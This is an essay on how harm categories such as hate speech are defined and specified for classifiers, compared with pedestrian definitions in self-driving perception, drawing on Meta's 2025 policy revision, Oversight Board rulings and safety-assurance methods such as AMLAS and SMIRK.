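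Guarini drew a different conclusion and described the network's behaviour with contributory standards, which state that a feature always counts in one direction, though its weight may vary by case. Killing, for example, counts against an action, but self-defence may outweigh it. Such standards can be true without settling any case alone, so they would not complete a definition, but they would give labellers some guidance about what to look for.

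Guarini's network had an easier task than a hate-speech classifier. He had reduced each case to a few phrases about the agent, the act, the motive and the consequence, so the network didn't have to pick out the relevant facts from a messy situation. He also chose the verdicts. The network learned a pattern in them, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect, but a network trained on the opposite verdicts would presumably have learned a pattern too.

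Slurs are a good test of whether contributory standards suit harm categories. A standard that always counts a slur towards hate speech can still give it almost no weight when members of the targeted group use it for each other. But when they use it affectionately, the slur seems to count *against* reading the post as hateful, and a standard that counts slurs in only one direction can't allow for that. A guide can add an exception for this use, but a particularist would predict that more exceptions will always be needed.

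### New cases and disputes about the point

Even a word whose meaning nobody disputes may not cover every new case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in a 1945 essay. He imagined a creature that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle whether this creature is a cat, because nobody had reason to plan for it. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over particular shades, whereas people may apply a word with open texture confidently until something strange turns up.

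Hart took the term into law. In his best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. It plainly bans cars, but it may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought this problem arises because rule makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not fully decided what they want. When the toy car arrives, somebody has to choose between quiet in the park and children's enjoyment of the toy.

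"Pedestrian" shares this problem. A guide written before electric unicycles were on sale would have no rule for them, and it could be unclear whether a person walking in a powered exoskeleton is travelling on foot. Developers can usually settle such cases by asking what information the car needs. A program that predicts movement should probably group the unicycle's rider with cyclists, as it would someone on an electric scooter. Developers still have to make a choice, but people who want the car to avoid hitting anyone would make it for much the same reasons.

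Hate speech has open texture too. A new meme or code word may fit no existing rule, and somebody must decide whether it belongs in the category. But with hate speech, people may also disagree about the purpose that should guide the decision. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie discussed words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice". Using these words properly involves endless argument about what their proper use is. People use such a word to appraise something complex, and rival users give different weight to the parts of that thing. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

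"Hate speech" fits much of this description, and Bäumler and colleagues call it a contested concept. The fit isn't exact, because Gallie had valued achievements in mind and people condemn hate speech. He also required that all sides trace their use of the concept to a shared model. It is doubtful that hate speech has one, although wartime propaganda against Jews may come close.

The dispute over which groups count is an example of disagreement about the category's purpose. Some theorists hold that abuse of a dominant group is fundamentally different from abuse of a marginalised one because it doesn't recall the same history of violence. A post calling men vermin falls outside the category if its purpose is to protect people with that history, but inside if its purpose is to keep public discussion civil. Bäumler and colleagues recommend a definition that doesn't limit the groups, since limits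 often depend on culture and new targets can emerge. That is sensible for a survey of many datasets, but it will not persuade someone who thinks hate speech deserves a separate name because of that history.

Giving each side its own word is one way to tell a dispute about the point of a category from a difference in labelling convention. Cityscapes and Scale AI label skateboarders differently. If they used the labels "person without a vehicle" and "person outside a car", each could keep its own boundary and little would be left to argue about. People who disagree about hate speech could likewise adopt "attack on any group" and "attack on a marginalised group", but they would still disagree about which of the two deserves removal, which was probably their original dispute.

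By the same test, "pedestrian" can also raise such disputes. New labels would not settle whose safety a car should put first in an unavoidable collision. But engineers can build and check a pedestrian detector without answering that question. Developers of a hate speech classifier need some answer to the dispute over values before they can tell labellers which posts to flag.

### What trained models can show

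If hate speech had a simple descriptive pattern, a model trained on attacks against one group might also recognise attacks on another. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tested this with DistilBERT, a small language model. They built collections of posts about ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, Jews, and white people, then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on all of them.

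They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 scores often fell from over 70 on the group a classifier had trained on to below 40 on another. The researchers had adjusted the data so that 30% of posts were hateful. A program that flagged every post would therefore have a precision of 30% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 46. Many of the transferred classifiers scored lower than this program, which needs no training.

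The words most typical of each collection suggest why. "Oven" and "gas" were typical of hate against Jews, "bomb" of hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people. Learning to react to "oven" does not teach a classifier to react to "bathroom", so hate speech looks rather shapeless at the level of vocabulary. But readers who know the history can describe how many of these words are used, such as to allude to a genocide or repeat a stereotype. Those descriptions depend on social facts, and it is not obvious that all of them are evaluations.

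Hate speech classifiers transferred better between race and religion than from either to gender and sexuality. Yoder and colleagues think this may be because abusive posts blur race and religion, for instance by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group. A pedestrian detector trained only on walking adults might similarly miss wheelchair users, but that wouldn't mean the two groups have no physical features in common. Poor transfer shows that a particular model didn't learn a shared pattern from particular examples, but it is weak evidence that no such pattern exists.

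In the same study, models trained on hate against marginalised groups lost less accuracy on dominant groups than models did in the other comparisons. Removing posts about dominant groups improved results significantly on two of seven datasets, but removing a comparable set of other posts also improved results on two. The language of the two kinds of abuse may therefore be fairly similar. That doesn't settle the dispute over whether both should count as hate speech, because the theorists who separate them appeal to history and power, which a classifier trained on wording alone cannot measure.

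These results are old for this field. Larger language models learn from vast amounts of text before they see any labelled posts, so they may already connect "oven" with the Holocaust. More capable models could therefore transfer better between groups, but they would not remove the problem that Bäumler and colleagues describe in their 2025 survey. Datasets often rest on different understandings of hate speech, so the same label can mean different things. A classifier that does badly on a new dataset may have failed to recognise attacks, or it may have correctly applied its old definition to posts labelled under another.

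Disagreement between deployed systems has the same two possible causes. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems, including general language models and dedicated moderation tools, on the same large set of artificial sentences about many social groups. The systems differed markedly in how hateful they rated identical sentences, and more so for some groups than for others. Some flagged slurs even in sentences that praised the group, while others gave more weight to the whole sentence. An engineer could make the systems agree by training them all on one set of verdicts, but somebody would first have to decide whether a slur in a compliment is hate speech. The comparison covers models that developers have since replaced, and artificial sentences are simpler than real posts, so it cannot show how often current systems disagree in use.

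High scores on new posts would show that a program can learn a pattern in the verdicts of some group of labellers. That would support Jackson, Pettit and Smith on the narrow point about learning, but it wouldn't show that the labellers were right. Yoder and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, which capture what annotators identified as hate speech and not any "true sense" of it.

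If one platform's labellers count abuse of men as hate speech and another's do not, two classifiers could each learn their platform's labels almost perfectly and still disagree about such posts. Their accuracy scores, like a high kappa, would not help anyone decide which practice was better. A detector trained on Cityscapes also learns the labelling guide's rule on skateboarders, but its developers can check whether that rule helps a car avoid people. A similar check for the two platforms would require agreement about what removing a post is supposed to achieve.

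## Who decides what a harm category covers?

Judging a definition of hate speech requires some idea of what the definition is for. On a social network, the company usually decides that purpose and can change it. On January 7, 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, revised its rules on hateful posts. The new rules let users call most migrants thieves, which the old rules had banned.

### Choices inside a definition

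Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, do not propose a single definition of hate speech. Their team includes researchers in criminal law and communication science, and it lists five choices that anyone writing a definition has to make:

- Which groups can be targets. Belgian criminal law recognises groups defined by language, for example, and Dutch law does not.
- Whether attacks on a dominant group count. A definition can include them, exclude them, or include only the worst, such as calls for violence.
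- Whether the speaker matters. A definition might exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group, allow artists more freedom, or treat powerful speakers more strictly.
- What ties the abuse to the group. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it becomes hate speech only if the text also contains a slur, a stereotype or a reference to the group.
- Which consequences matter. Most definitions cover speech that could incite violence or hatred. Some add discrimination, and Dutch law adds insults to a group.

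Khurana and colleagues require hate speech to be tied to a group but leave the other criteria partly open. They give three options for dominant groups and separate yes-or-no choices on discrimination and insults, which allows 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 definitions before anyone has chosen the groups.

Definitions also differ over whether intent or effect counts. Intent matters when a speaker quotes an insult. Effects matter too, but even a criminal court needs proof only that the words were liable to incite, not that they harmed anyone.

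Many dataset builders don't state these choices. Of the 20 English-language datasets that Khurana and colleagues compared, 18 specified target groups, four covered only non-dominant groups, and none mentioned the speaker. A developer who trains a classifier on one of these datasets adopts whatever its labellers assumed about anything the builders left unstated.

Khurana and colleagues think a classifier's purpose should determine how it defines hate speech. A social network may want a broad definition to keep its users safe, while a system that supports law enforcement needs a narrow one. An engineer would also defend a boundary for "pedestrian" by pointing to the classifier's purpose, and the defence works if the people affected accept that purpose.

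### One post, three verdicts

Whether the post that calls migrants an infestation counts as hate speech depends on which existing definition is applied. A 2008 European Union framework decision requires member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list does not include immigration status, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that "migrants" stood for people of particular origins and that the post incited hatred of them. Member states can protect further groups, so the post could be a crime in one country and lawful in another.

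UN human rights law protects speech by default. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by a clear rule, for a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and no more than necessary. Article 20 concerns incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action gives six factors for judging how dangerous speech is: context, speaker, intent, content and form, reach, and the likelihood of harm. The infestation post calls for no action, so it would probably not count as incitement if an obscure account published it at a calm time, but it might if a party leader published it during a riot.

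Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy sorts attacks into two tiers and protects migrants only against Tier 1, the more severe. Tier 1 includes comparisons with insects, microbes, and animals that people regard as inferior, so Meta would probably remove the infestation post. Tier 2 covers insults and calls for exclusion.

The European verdict depends mainly on the list of groups, the UN verdict on the likely consequences, and Meta's on what the post compares migrants to. These verdicts do not depend on different readings of the post.

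### What Meta changed

Meta's February 2024 version of the policy shows what the revision changed for migrants. Each row of the table concerns a statement about all or most migrants.

| Statement | February 2024 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Compares them to insects | banned | banned |
| Calls them rapists or murderers | banned | banned |
| Calls them thieves | banned | allowed |
| Calls them filth | banned | allowed |
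| Calls for keeping them out | allowed | allowed |

The middle rows changed because Meta removed "filth" from Tier 1 and moved lesser crimes to Tier 2. The Oversight Board, a panel that reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, reads the rule on thieves the same way. Because of these changes, a post calling migrants filth was not banned throughout, but the infestation post was.

The Star's *Campaigners fear spike in hate speech as Meta lifts restrictions* (2025) reported that Meta had removed its bans on calling women "household objects or property" and transgender people "it". The article also listed the ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment as removed, but the current policy bans such comparisons as a harmful stereotype.

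Meta also changed its stated reasons. In the 2024 text, it wrote that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion and may promote offline violence. Meta has since removed that sentence but kept the one before it, about people speaking more freely when they don't feel attacked.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Fortune (2025) quoted the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the old restrictions on immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse". This argument concerns the purpose of the rules and does not depend on any discovery about the posts.

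The revision matters for classifiers because Meta reviews and updates its training data as its policies evolve, according to its page on an Oversight Board case, *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025). A "violation" label on a post calling migrants thieves was correct in 2024 but would be wrong now, even though nobody has edited the post. Similarly, old map labels become wrong when a city moves a stop line.

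Meta's January 2025 policy revision changed only which posts break its rules. If calling migrants thieves wronged them in December 2024, it still wronged them in February 2025. A policy can therefore be more or less accurate about which posts wrong people.

Meta states in its *Human rights report* (2026) that it respects the right to equality by not allowing hateful conduct "as defined in our policy". That statement would be true however narrowly Meta defined hateful conduct. In the same report, Meta lists the January revision among its measures to protect freedom of expression.

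A critic who thinks the policy now poorly matches the wrong of hate speech needs a standard outside the policy, such as national law. According to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, several kinds of speech that Meta now allows are illegal in most European countries, and Meta added a link through which European users can request removal on legal grounds. But legislators can also misjudge what makes hate speech wrong, and the law may reasonably leave some wrongs unpunished.

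Defenders of the revision can argue that the old policy, not the new one, fit badly. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the change and noted Meta's admission that it believes 10–20% of its daily removals are mistakes. A high error rate is a good reason to simplify the rules or enforce them more carefully, but it has little bearing on whether calling migrants thieves belongs in the category, because reviewers can misapply a good definition.

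### Does the owner need anyone's permission?

One view is that a company defining hate speech for a large share of the world's internet users is governing them, and owes them clear rules, reasons and some say in the outcome, as a government would. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) takes a similar position. It applies the tests of Article 19 to Meta and cites a UN expert's view that companies don't have governments' obligations but have enough impact to face the same kind of questions about users' speech. The expert adds that a company whose rules depart from international standards should explain why in advance.

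On this view, Meta has fallen short regardless of what its rules contain. The Board found that Meta had enforced one version of the policy worldwide for months while publishing it only in American English. It also criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without publishing anything about any prior review of their effects on human rights. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and considered safeguards such as user reports and its other policies.

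The Board also objects to the policy's vocabulary. Meta now permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, citing discourse about "transgenderism", a word that advocacy groups consider demeaning. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* quotes the Board's view that Meta must try to frame its policies neutrally for its rules to be legitimate. In June 2025, Meta promised only to consider other wording (*Gender Identity Debate Videos*, 2024), and the current policy still contains the word.

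A company could answer that it is more like a newspaper than a state. Newspapers choose which letters to print without consulting the people the letters insult, and dissatisfied readers can go elsewhere. This answer is weaker for a social network where someone's family, customers and political opponents all have accounts, because leaving is harder. It also fits poorly with Meta's commitment to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

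Even if the governance view is right, a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good definition, and a company can write a good one without consulting anyone. Legitimacy gives people who disagree with a definition a reason to accept it for now. People who disagree with Cityscapes labeling skateboarders as riders hardly need such a reason.

### Ways of sharing the decision

The simplest proposal is to consult the targets of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues call it vital to include members of target groups among the labellers, because those members are more likely to notice subtle attacks. The paper does not test this advice.

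One of the two posts in the Oversight Board's ruling on EU migration policies used a Polish word for Black people that Meta did not treat as a slur, because it considered the word historically neutral. Most of the Board disagreed, relying on dictionaries, guidance from the Polish Language Council, and especially the fact that the people the word describes regard it as derogatory and harmful. A minority accepted that the word may be offensive but wanted clearer evidence that it inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, as Meta's definition of a slur requires. Consultation helped establish how the word is used, but the members still disagreed about how much harm a slur must do.

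Consultation also depends on who takes part. The Board received 18 public comments on the two posts, 15 of them from Europe, and the comment period closed before Meta announced its revision. In its reply, *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), Meta agreed to involve outside groups earlier in its yearly review of slurs, which gives them a say over individual words but not over whether Tier 2 should protect migrants.

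A jury-style model predicts how each labeller would vote, and its developer picks a panel whose predicted verdict the classifier uses. Suppose 70% of migrants and 30% of other people would call a certain post hate speech. A panel of ten migrants and two others would produce 10 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.6 votes for hate speech on average, which is a majority. A panel of two migrants and ten others would produce only 4.4, although nobody's opinion has changed. Jury-style models make the choice of whose votes count explicit, which a majority vote among anonymous crowdworkers does not, but somebody still has to choose the panel.

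Meta uses a related method to add context to misleading posts. In its Community Notes program, users in the United States write the notes, and a note appears only if enough contributors who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, so one side cannot outvote the other. Applied to hate speech, this rule would probably yield few verdicts on posts about migrants, because contributors who have disagreed in the past would often disagree about these posts too.

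Appeal bodies can overrule the owner on particular posts. Meta must obey the Oversight Board's decision on a post, but the Board's policy recommendations are not binding. In the second of the two migration cases, a German image stated that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta's rule protects migrants from such claims only if the claim covers more than half of the group, and its reviewers leave a post up when this is unclear. Most of the Board thought the post plainly generalised about immigrants, and ordered Meta to remove it. They also recommended reversing the presumption, so that an unqualified claim would count as a claim about the whole group. Meta kept the presumption, replying that a reversal would probably restrict legitimate speech.

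The ruling also came late. Users posted both items before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, but the Board did not rule until April 2025. By then, the Polish post had about 170,000 views.

The Board's independence is limited because Meta funds it (Reuters, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, as it was for the presumption, so that number doesn't measure influence. Critics also object to the Board's own judgements. Tech Policy Press' *Meta’s Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* calls one of its decisions disastrous for allowing two posts that the article considers anti-trans.

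### Whether pedestrians are any different

Definitions in perception are value choices too. A wheelchair user might reasonably ask who gave the builders of nuScenes the authority to leave wheelchairs out of their test. Engineers also decide how certain a detection must be before a car brakes, though pedestrians did not elect them.

That last decision can be written down. Let p be the probability that an item belongs to the class, M the cost of missing a member and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm:

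p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for a shadow, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is there is above 1%. Engineers may argue for a ratio of 999 instead of 99, and needless braking can itself cause a crash. But hardly anyone thinks a needless stop is generally worse than hitting a pedestrian.

The same formula applies to removing posts, but there people disagree about which error is worse. Someone who thinks a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as leaving up a hateful post would remove a post only if the probability that it is hateful were above 90%. In 2025, Meta tuned its systems to require much higher confidence before removing most content. The dispute over the German post is also partly about which error is worse, because a presumption determines which mistake reviewers will make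 when a post is unclear.

People who disagree about how to define pedestrians can usually point to a result they all regard as a failure. If a car hits a wheelchair user because its software ignored wheelchairs, the software's builders will not defend the outcome as a success for their definition. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, condemned Meta's revision as abandoning safeguards for immigrants and other groups, and would count an increase in posts calling migrants thieves as a failure. Kaplan might see the increase as an unwelcome but acceptable result of open political debate, or as evidence that the debate had become open. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, supported more freedom of expression but hoped that Meta would apply the lighter rules uniformly, not only to contentious topics in American politics. The three could agree on every fact about the posts and still disagree about whether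 the revision had worked.

This is a better reason for separating the two tasks than the claim that only one involves values, but it applies to only part of hate speech. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* describes three posts from the British riots of summer 2024 that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims. The members unanimously ordered their removal but divided over the German post, which did not call for violence. The majority cited the cumulative effect of such posts on migrants, while the minority would have required violence, discrimination or hostility to be likely and imminent.

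The infestation post is like the German one in this respect. Placing it in Meta's Tier 1 would not settle the disagreement, because the Board has also left up posts that broke a rule. In a case about South Africa's apartheid-era flag, the Board found that the posts violated Meta's rules but decided that international standards on free expression protected them. Most members thought removal was not the least intrusive way to address the harm.

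## Which perception engineering methods work for harm categories?

A company that runs a hate speech classifier must specify it even though people disagree about what removing posts should achieve. Perception engineers also work without a complete definition. They identify the hazards, set a safety requirement, define the class, write down as much of the specification as they can, set requirements for the data, give labellers rules, and verify the finished program. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* covers most of this sequence. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the guidance to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. They published its whole safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough.

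### Hazards and requirements

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when no pedestrian is there, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but judged that the driver can still prevent a collision by braking. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

A hate speech classifier has a similar pair of hazards, since it can miss a hateful post or flag an innocent one. Developers can also ask who could limit the damage, because a reader can block the writer and a writer can appeal. But the classifier's two hazards have no common scale. An engineer can compare SMIRK's hazards because both end in injuries, whereas leaving up the infestation post and deleting a migrant's quotation of it harm different people in different ways.

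Developers following AMLAS should also trace how a failure of the machine-learning component leads to a hazard. They can do this for bomb-making instructions, because someone might follow the instructions and hurt people. It is harder for the infestation post, because if the post wrongs migrants only through what it says about them, there is no later event to trace.

SMIRK's safety requirement, which follows from its hazards, is to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned the "if" and the "only if" into separate requirements with numerical targets. Within 80 metres, for example, the software must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images. Even in this perception task, the 93% is partly a convention, because it came from an example in AMLAS, though they then checked it in a feasibility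 study and in system tests.

AMLAS suggests basing the acceptable level of risk on the performance of an existing system, published standards, or the views of the people affected. A platform could do all three by comparing its classifier with human reviewers, consulting the law and asking users. But AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and it explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to that component are correct. The carmaker has to justify those requirements in the safety case for the whole vehicle. For hate speech, most of the dispute is about whether the requirements are correct.

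### Writing down the part that can be specified

Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road "who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". One of the seven sources of uncertainty in perception they list is "conceptual uncertainty", which arises when people can interpret a definition differently. They suggest measuring it by expert review, or by how often labellers disagree and what they say about it. Engineers can then clarify the definition, which works if the people who interpreted it differently accept the clarification, as they usually will with pedestrians.

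SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues state that it is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. This excludes wheelchair users, which is acceptable for a demonstrator that is not permitted in real cars. A developer of a hate speech classifier can be equally open about the limits of its definition by naming the policy it applies and the policy's owner and date, although this only makes the definition clear and does not make it right.

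Since no definition settles every image, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* replaces the complete specification that the car industry's standard expects with two documents:

- The strongest partial specification that engineers can write. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input. A partial one may allow several, but every output must satisfy its conditions. The strongest version leaves as little as possible for the program to learn from examples.
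- A specification of the data, which states what the examples must cover.

The written conditions apply to every possible input but leave many undecided, and the examples show the program how to handle those.

A platform that protects migrants could write a partial specification for hate speech. Its sufficient condition might be that the writer asserts, in his or her own voice, that a protected group as a whole is vermin. Its necessary condition might be that the post refers to people, directly or by allusion. These correspond to the standing body and the 8-foot limit in the pedestrian example. The infestation post meets the sufficient condition, an ordinary pest-control advertisement fails the necessary one, and a migrant's post quoting the insult is undecided. A program would still need a way to recognise when writers are speaking in their own voice, just as a pedestrian detector needs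 a way to recognise a leg.

Developers run into difficulty when they try to strengthen these conditions. Adding "the group must be a marginalised one" to the necessary condition would settle many undecided posts, but only by taking a side in the dispute over whether attacks on dominant groups count as hate speech.

### Invariants

Salay and Czarnecki also specify a classifier by stating which changes to an input must leave its output alone. They call such a change an invariant. For a classifier F and a change g, the condition is:

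F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I

In their example, g moves the contents of an image one pixel to the right. If the original image shows a pedestrian, so does the shifted one. In other invariants, g might add snow, change the lighting or clutter the background. Engineers can test an invariant on unlabelled images, because they only have to compare the program's two answers. They can also use it to make new training examples, since the shifted image has the same label as the original.

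The same method gives candidate invariants for the infestation post:

| Change to the post | Should the label stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Write "infestati0n" with a zero | yes, since readers still recognise the word |
| Replace "infestation" with "plague of vermin" | yes, if readers take the two phrases to convey the same thing |
| Change the writer from a politician to a private person | disputed, because some definitions consider the speaker |
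| Replace "migrants" with another protected group | disputed, because policies can protect groups to different degrees |

The image shift has exceptions too. A person at the edge of the frame may disappear when the picture moves, and a shift of several hundred pixels could put a figure inside a shop window, where Salay and Czarnecki's rule about mannequins would exclude it. People can settle these exceptions by looking at the picture. Engineers might also have exposed the fault that the NTSB described in Uber's software with a version of this test, by moving a simulated walker from a crosswalk to the middle of the block and checking that the label stayed "pedestrian".

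Replacing one protected group with another should presumably not change whether a post breaks a rule against comparing people to vermin. Under Meta's current policy, the label does stay the same for comparisons to insects, but it can change for "are thieves", which Meta allows about migrants but bans about groups with fuller protection. A classifier that correctly applies the policy must therefore fail some tests that expect the same label after the replacement. Someone who thinks all groups deserve the same protection would blame the policy for this. If the replacement is a dominant group, expecting the same label would also be wrong to someone who thinks hate speech rules exist to protect marginalised groups.

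The swap can also change what a post means. A remark about ovens may allude to genocide if it is about Jews but not if it is about Canadians. So a classifier that changes its answer after a swap may be faulty, may be following a policy that treats the groups differently, or may have detected a real difference in meaning. By contrast, a pedestrian detector that changes its answer after a one-pixel shift in the middle of the frame is faulty.

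The policy's owner can remove some of this ambiguity by deciding which groups are interchangeable and for which attacks. Testers can then count it as an error when swapping those groups changes the classifier's answer, unless the swap also alters the text's meaning. The test can't show whether the owner's decision was right.

Some constraints on content are hardly disputed. Salay and Czarnecki use the term "equivariant" for a change to the input that must change the output in a known way. If a developer replaces every reference to people in a post with a reference to moths, the classifier's answer should be "no", unless readers take the moths to stand for people. People on opposite sides of the argument about migrants could accept this constraint.

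### Requirements for the data

AMLAS requires data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To check completeness, developers list the ways in which inputs vary and look for missing combinations. One of its examples has 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A developer could do the same for posts, where ten target groups, six kinds of attack, three stances (asserting, quoting and rejecting the attack) and two styles (open and coded) give 360 combinations. The check would show, for example, whether the data lacked posts that quote an insult against migrants. Developers would have to update this list more often than one for road signs, because writers invent new codes to avoid removal.

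Salay and Czarnecki want riskier inputs to be better represented, so that the program makes fewer errors on them. For hate speech, this again requires someone to rank the harms. Perception data can involve moral choices too. Adult women make up 31% of pedestrians killed in traffic in Sweden, and Borg and colleagues raised the share of adult women in SMIRK's data to 37.5% to reduce a possible gender bias.

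SMIRK's developers could label their images accurately because the simulator placed every figure in the scene and could mark the exact pixels each one occupied. Street photographs and real posts don't offer this advantage. Developers of a text classifier can get something similar by generating sentences from a template, such as "[group] are [pest]", and labelling them all by one rule. The labels are then correct by construction, but only according to that rule. SMIRK's labels also depend on its developers' earlier decision to use eight figures from the simulator's catalogue as the pedestrians.

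When people must supply the labels, AMLAS recommends a consistent process for reaching agreement. It cites a study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of majority vote. A platform can use adjudication too. Adjudicators can correct a misreading of the post about migrants or find a clause that a labeler missed, but if the guide has no rule for the post, they will be making one.

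### Two rules for labellers

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) designed a template for labelling rules in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*. The carmaker, its supplier and the labelling firm first record what the data is for on a "negotiation card". Each rule then follows a fixed form: when something appears, in some context, the labeller shall take some action, with some constraint. Further fields give the reason for the rule and a way to check that labellers followed it.

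Their sample card already counts people pushing bicycles as pedestrians. The table lists that decision as a separate rule, next to a rule for the post about migrants on a platform that bans comparing migrants to vermin.

| Field | Person pushing a bicycle | Post about migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Accuracy-1 | Accuracy-2 |
| Scenario type | edge case | edge case |
| Link to the card | predict how each road user will move | remove attacks on protected groups |
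| When | a person on foot is pushing a bicycle | a post describes migrants, as a group, as an infestation |
| In | any urban street scene | public posts in English |
| The labeller shall | label the person "pedestrian" | label the post "hate speech" |
| With the constraint | the box covers the person and not the bicycle | unless the writer quotes the description to report or reject it |
| Reason | the person moves at walking speed and can stop or turn like a walker | describing people as vermin degrades them |
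| Acceptance check | in a weekly audit, at least 95% of the figures labelled "pedestrian" are on foot | in a weekly audit, at least 95% of the posts labelled "hate speech" break the written rule |
| Example | photographs of someone pushing a bicycle and someone riding one | the post, and a migrant's post quoting it |

Most of the fields work the same way for both rules. Labellers learn what to do from the identifier, trigger, action, constraint and example, and no missing field makes either rule harder to follow. The context field matters more for the hate speech post, because "infestation" may mean something different in another language or decade.

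The fields that explain the rule are harder to fill in for hate speech. An engineer can test the reason for the bicycle rule by measuring how fast people walk with bicycles. If they moved like cyclists, the project would have grounds to change the rule. No measurement can test the rule for the post in this way, because someone could accept research showing that such posts frighten migrants or encourage violence and still think that the platform should leave the post up. When Meta deleted its statement about offline violence, its ban on comparing migrants to insects lost part of its stated reason, but labellers could have kept applying the ban as before.

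The acceptance audits in both projects can catch labellers who ignored the rule. The bicycle project can also reveal a bad rule, if the car predicts movement poorly for people the labellers classified according to that rule. The hate speech audit can't do this because it compares labels only with the written rule.

Peng and colleagues' negotiation card has a similar limit. It can bring together companies that want the same car to work but have different data needs. Migrants, and users who object to removals, would not normally attend a meeting between a platform and its labelling firm, and some of them reject the goal the card would record.

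Their sample rules suggest a useful way to handle disputed boundaries. They class wheelchair users as riders but add a "wheelchair" label, because wheelchair users move more slowly than other riders. People labelling posts could likewise record the target, the accusation and whether the writer is quoting someone, and the platform could apply a separate rule to these facts to decide whether to ban the post. If it stopped banning posts that call migrants thieves, it could change the rule without having anyone reread the posts.

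The evidence for the template is still slight. Peng and colleagues compared it with 18 types of labelling error from the car industry, which have 44 causes in total. They judged that the card addresses 29 of these causes and the individual rules address 18, which suggests that many errors come from poor agreement about the task. But Peng and colleagues designed the template themselves, and their comparison did not include a trial with labellers. They also warn that subjectivity in language data may raise different problems.

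### What a collision can show

AMLAS tells developers to keep one set of data for a final check and hide it from the people who build the model. The testers should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Developers who saw those cases might fix only those examples and leave the general weakness in place. Borg and colleagues gave the final check to engineers from a different company and used three human figures that had not been used to build the model: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

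Within 80 metres, the model alone made 0.21 false detections per 100 images, over the limit of 0.1. A filter that rejects images unlike the training data cut this to 0.015. But within 50 metres, the filter raised the share of missed pedestrians from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the limit of 7%. Across all distances, most of the extra misses were images of the construction worker, where misses rose from 54 to 2,600. The filter had apparently treated an unfamiliar pedestrian as a non-pedestrian.

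All of these methods work for hate speech. A platform can hide test posts from its developers, hire outsiders to write difficult ones, and hold back posts about whole target groups, as SMIRK's testers held back pedestrian figures. These tests measure how well the classifier reproduces labels on unfamiliar posts.

SMIRK's testers also used a check that did not depend on labels. They ran 25 scenarios in which a simulated car was heading for a pedestrian, and recorded whether the two collided. SMIRK avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, it detected the pedestrian at the first possible moment but could not stop in time. In one of these, the pedestrian started only 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second. A collision therefore does not prove that perception failed, but engineers can replay it to find out what did. The scenarios were simple, with one person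 on a clear day and no other traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on real streets.

Judging a detection by its outcome can even correct its label. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as false if the model's box overlapped too little with the true one. With the filter on, most of the remaining false detections were boxes around distant children. The researchers argue that braking for those children would have been right, so these detections were not errors for the car.

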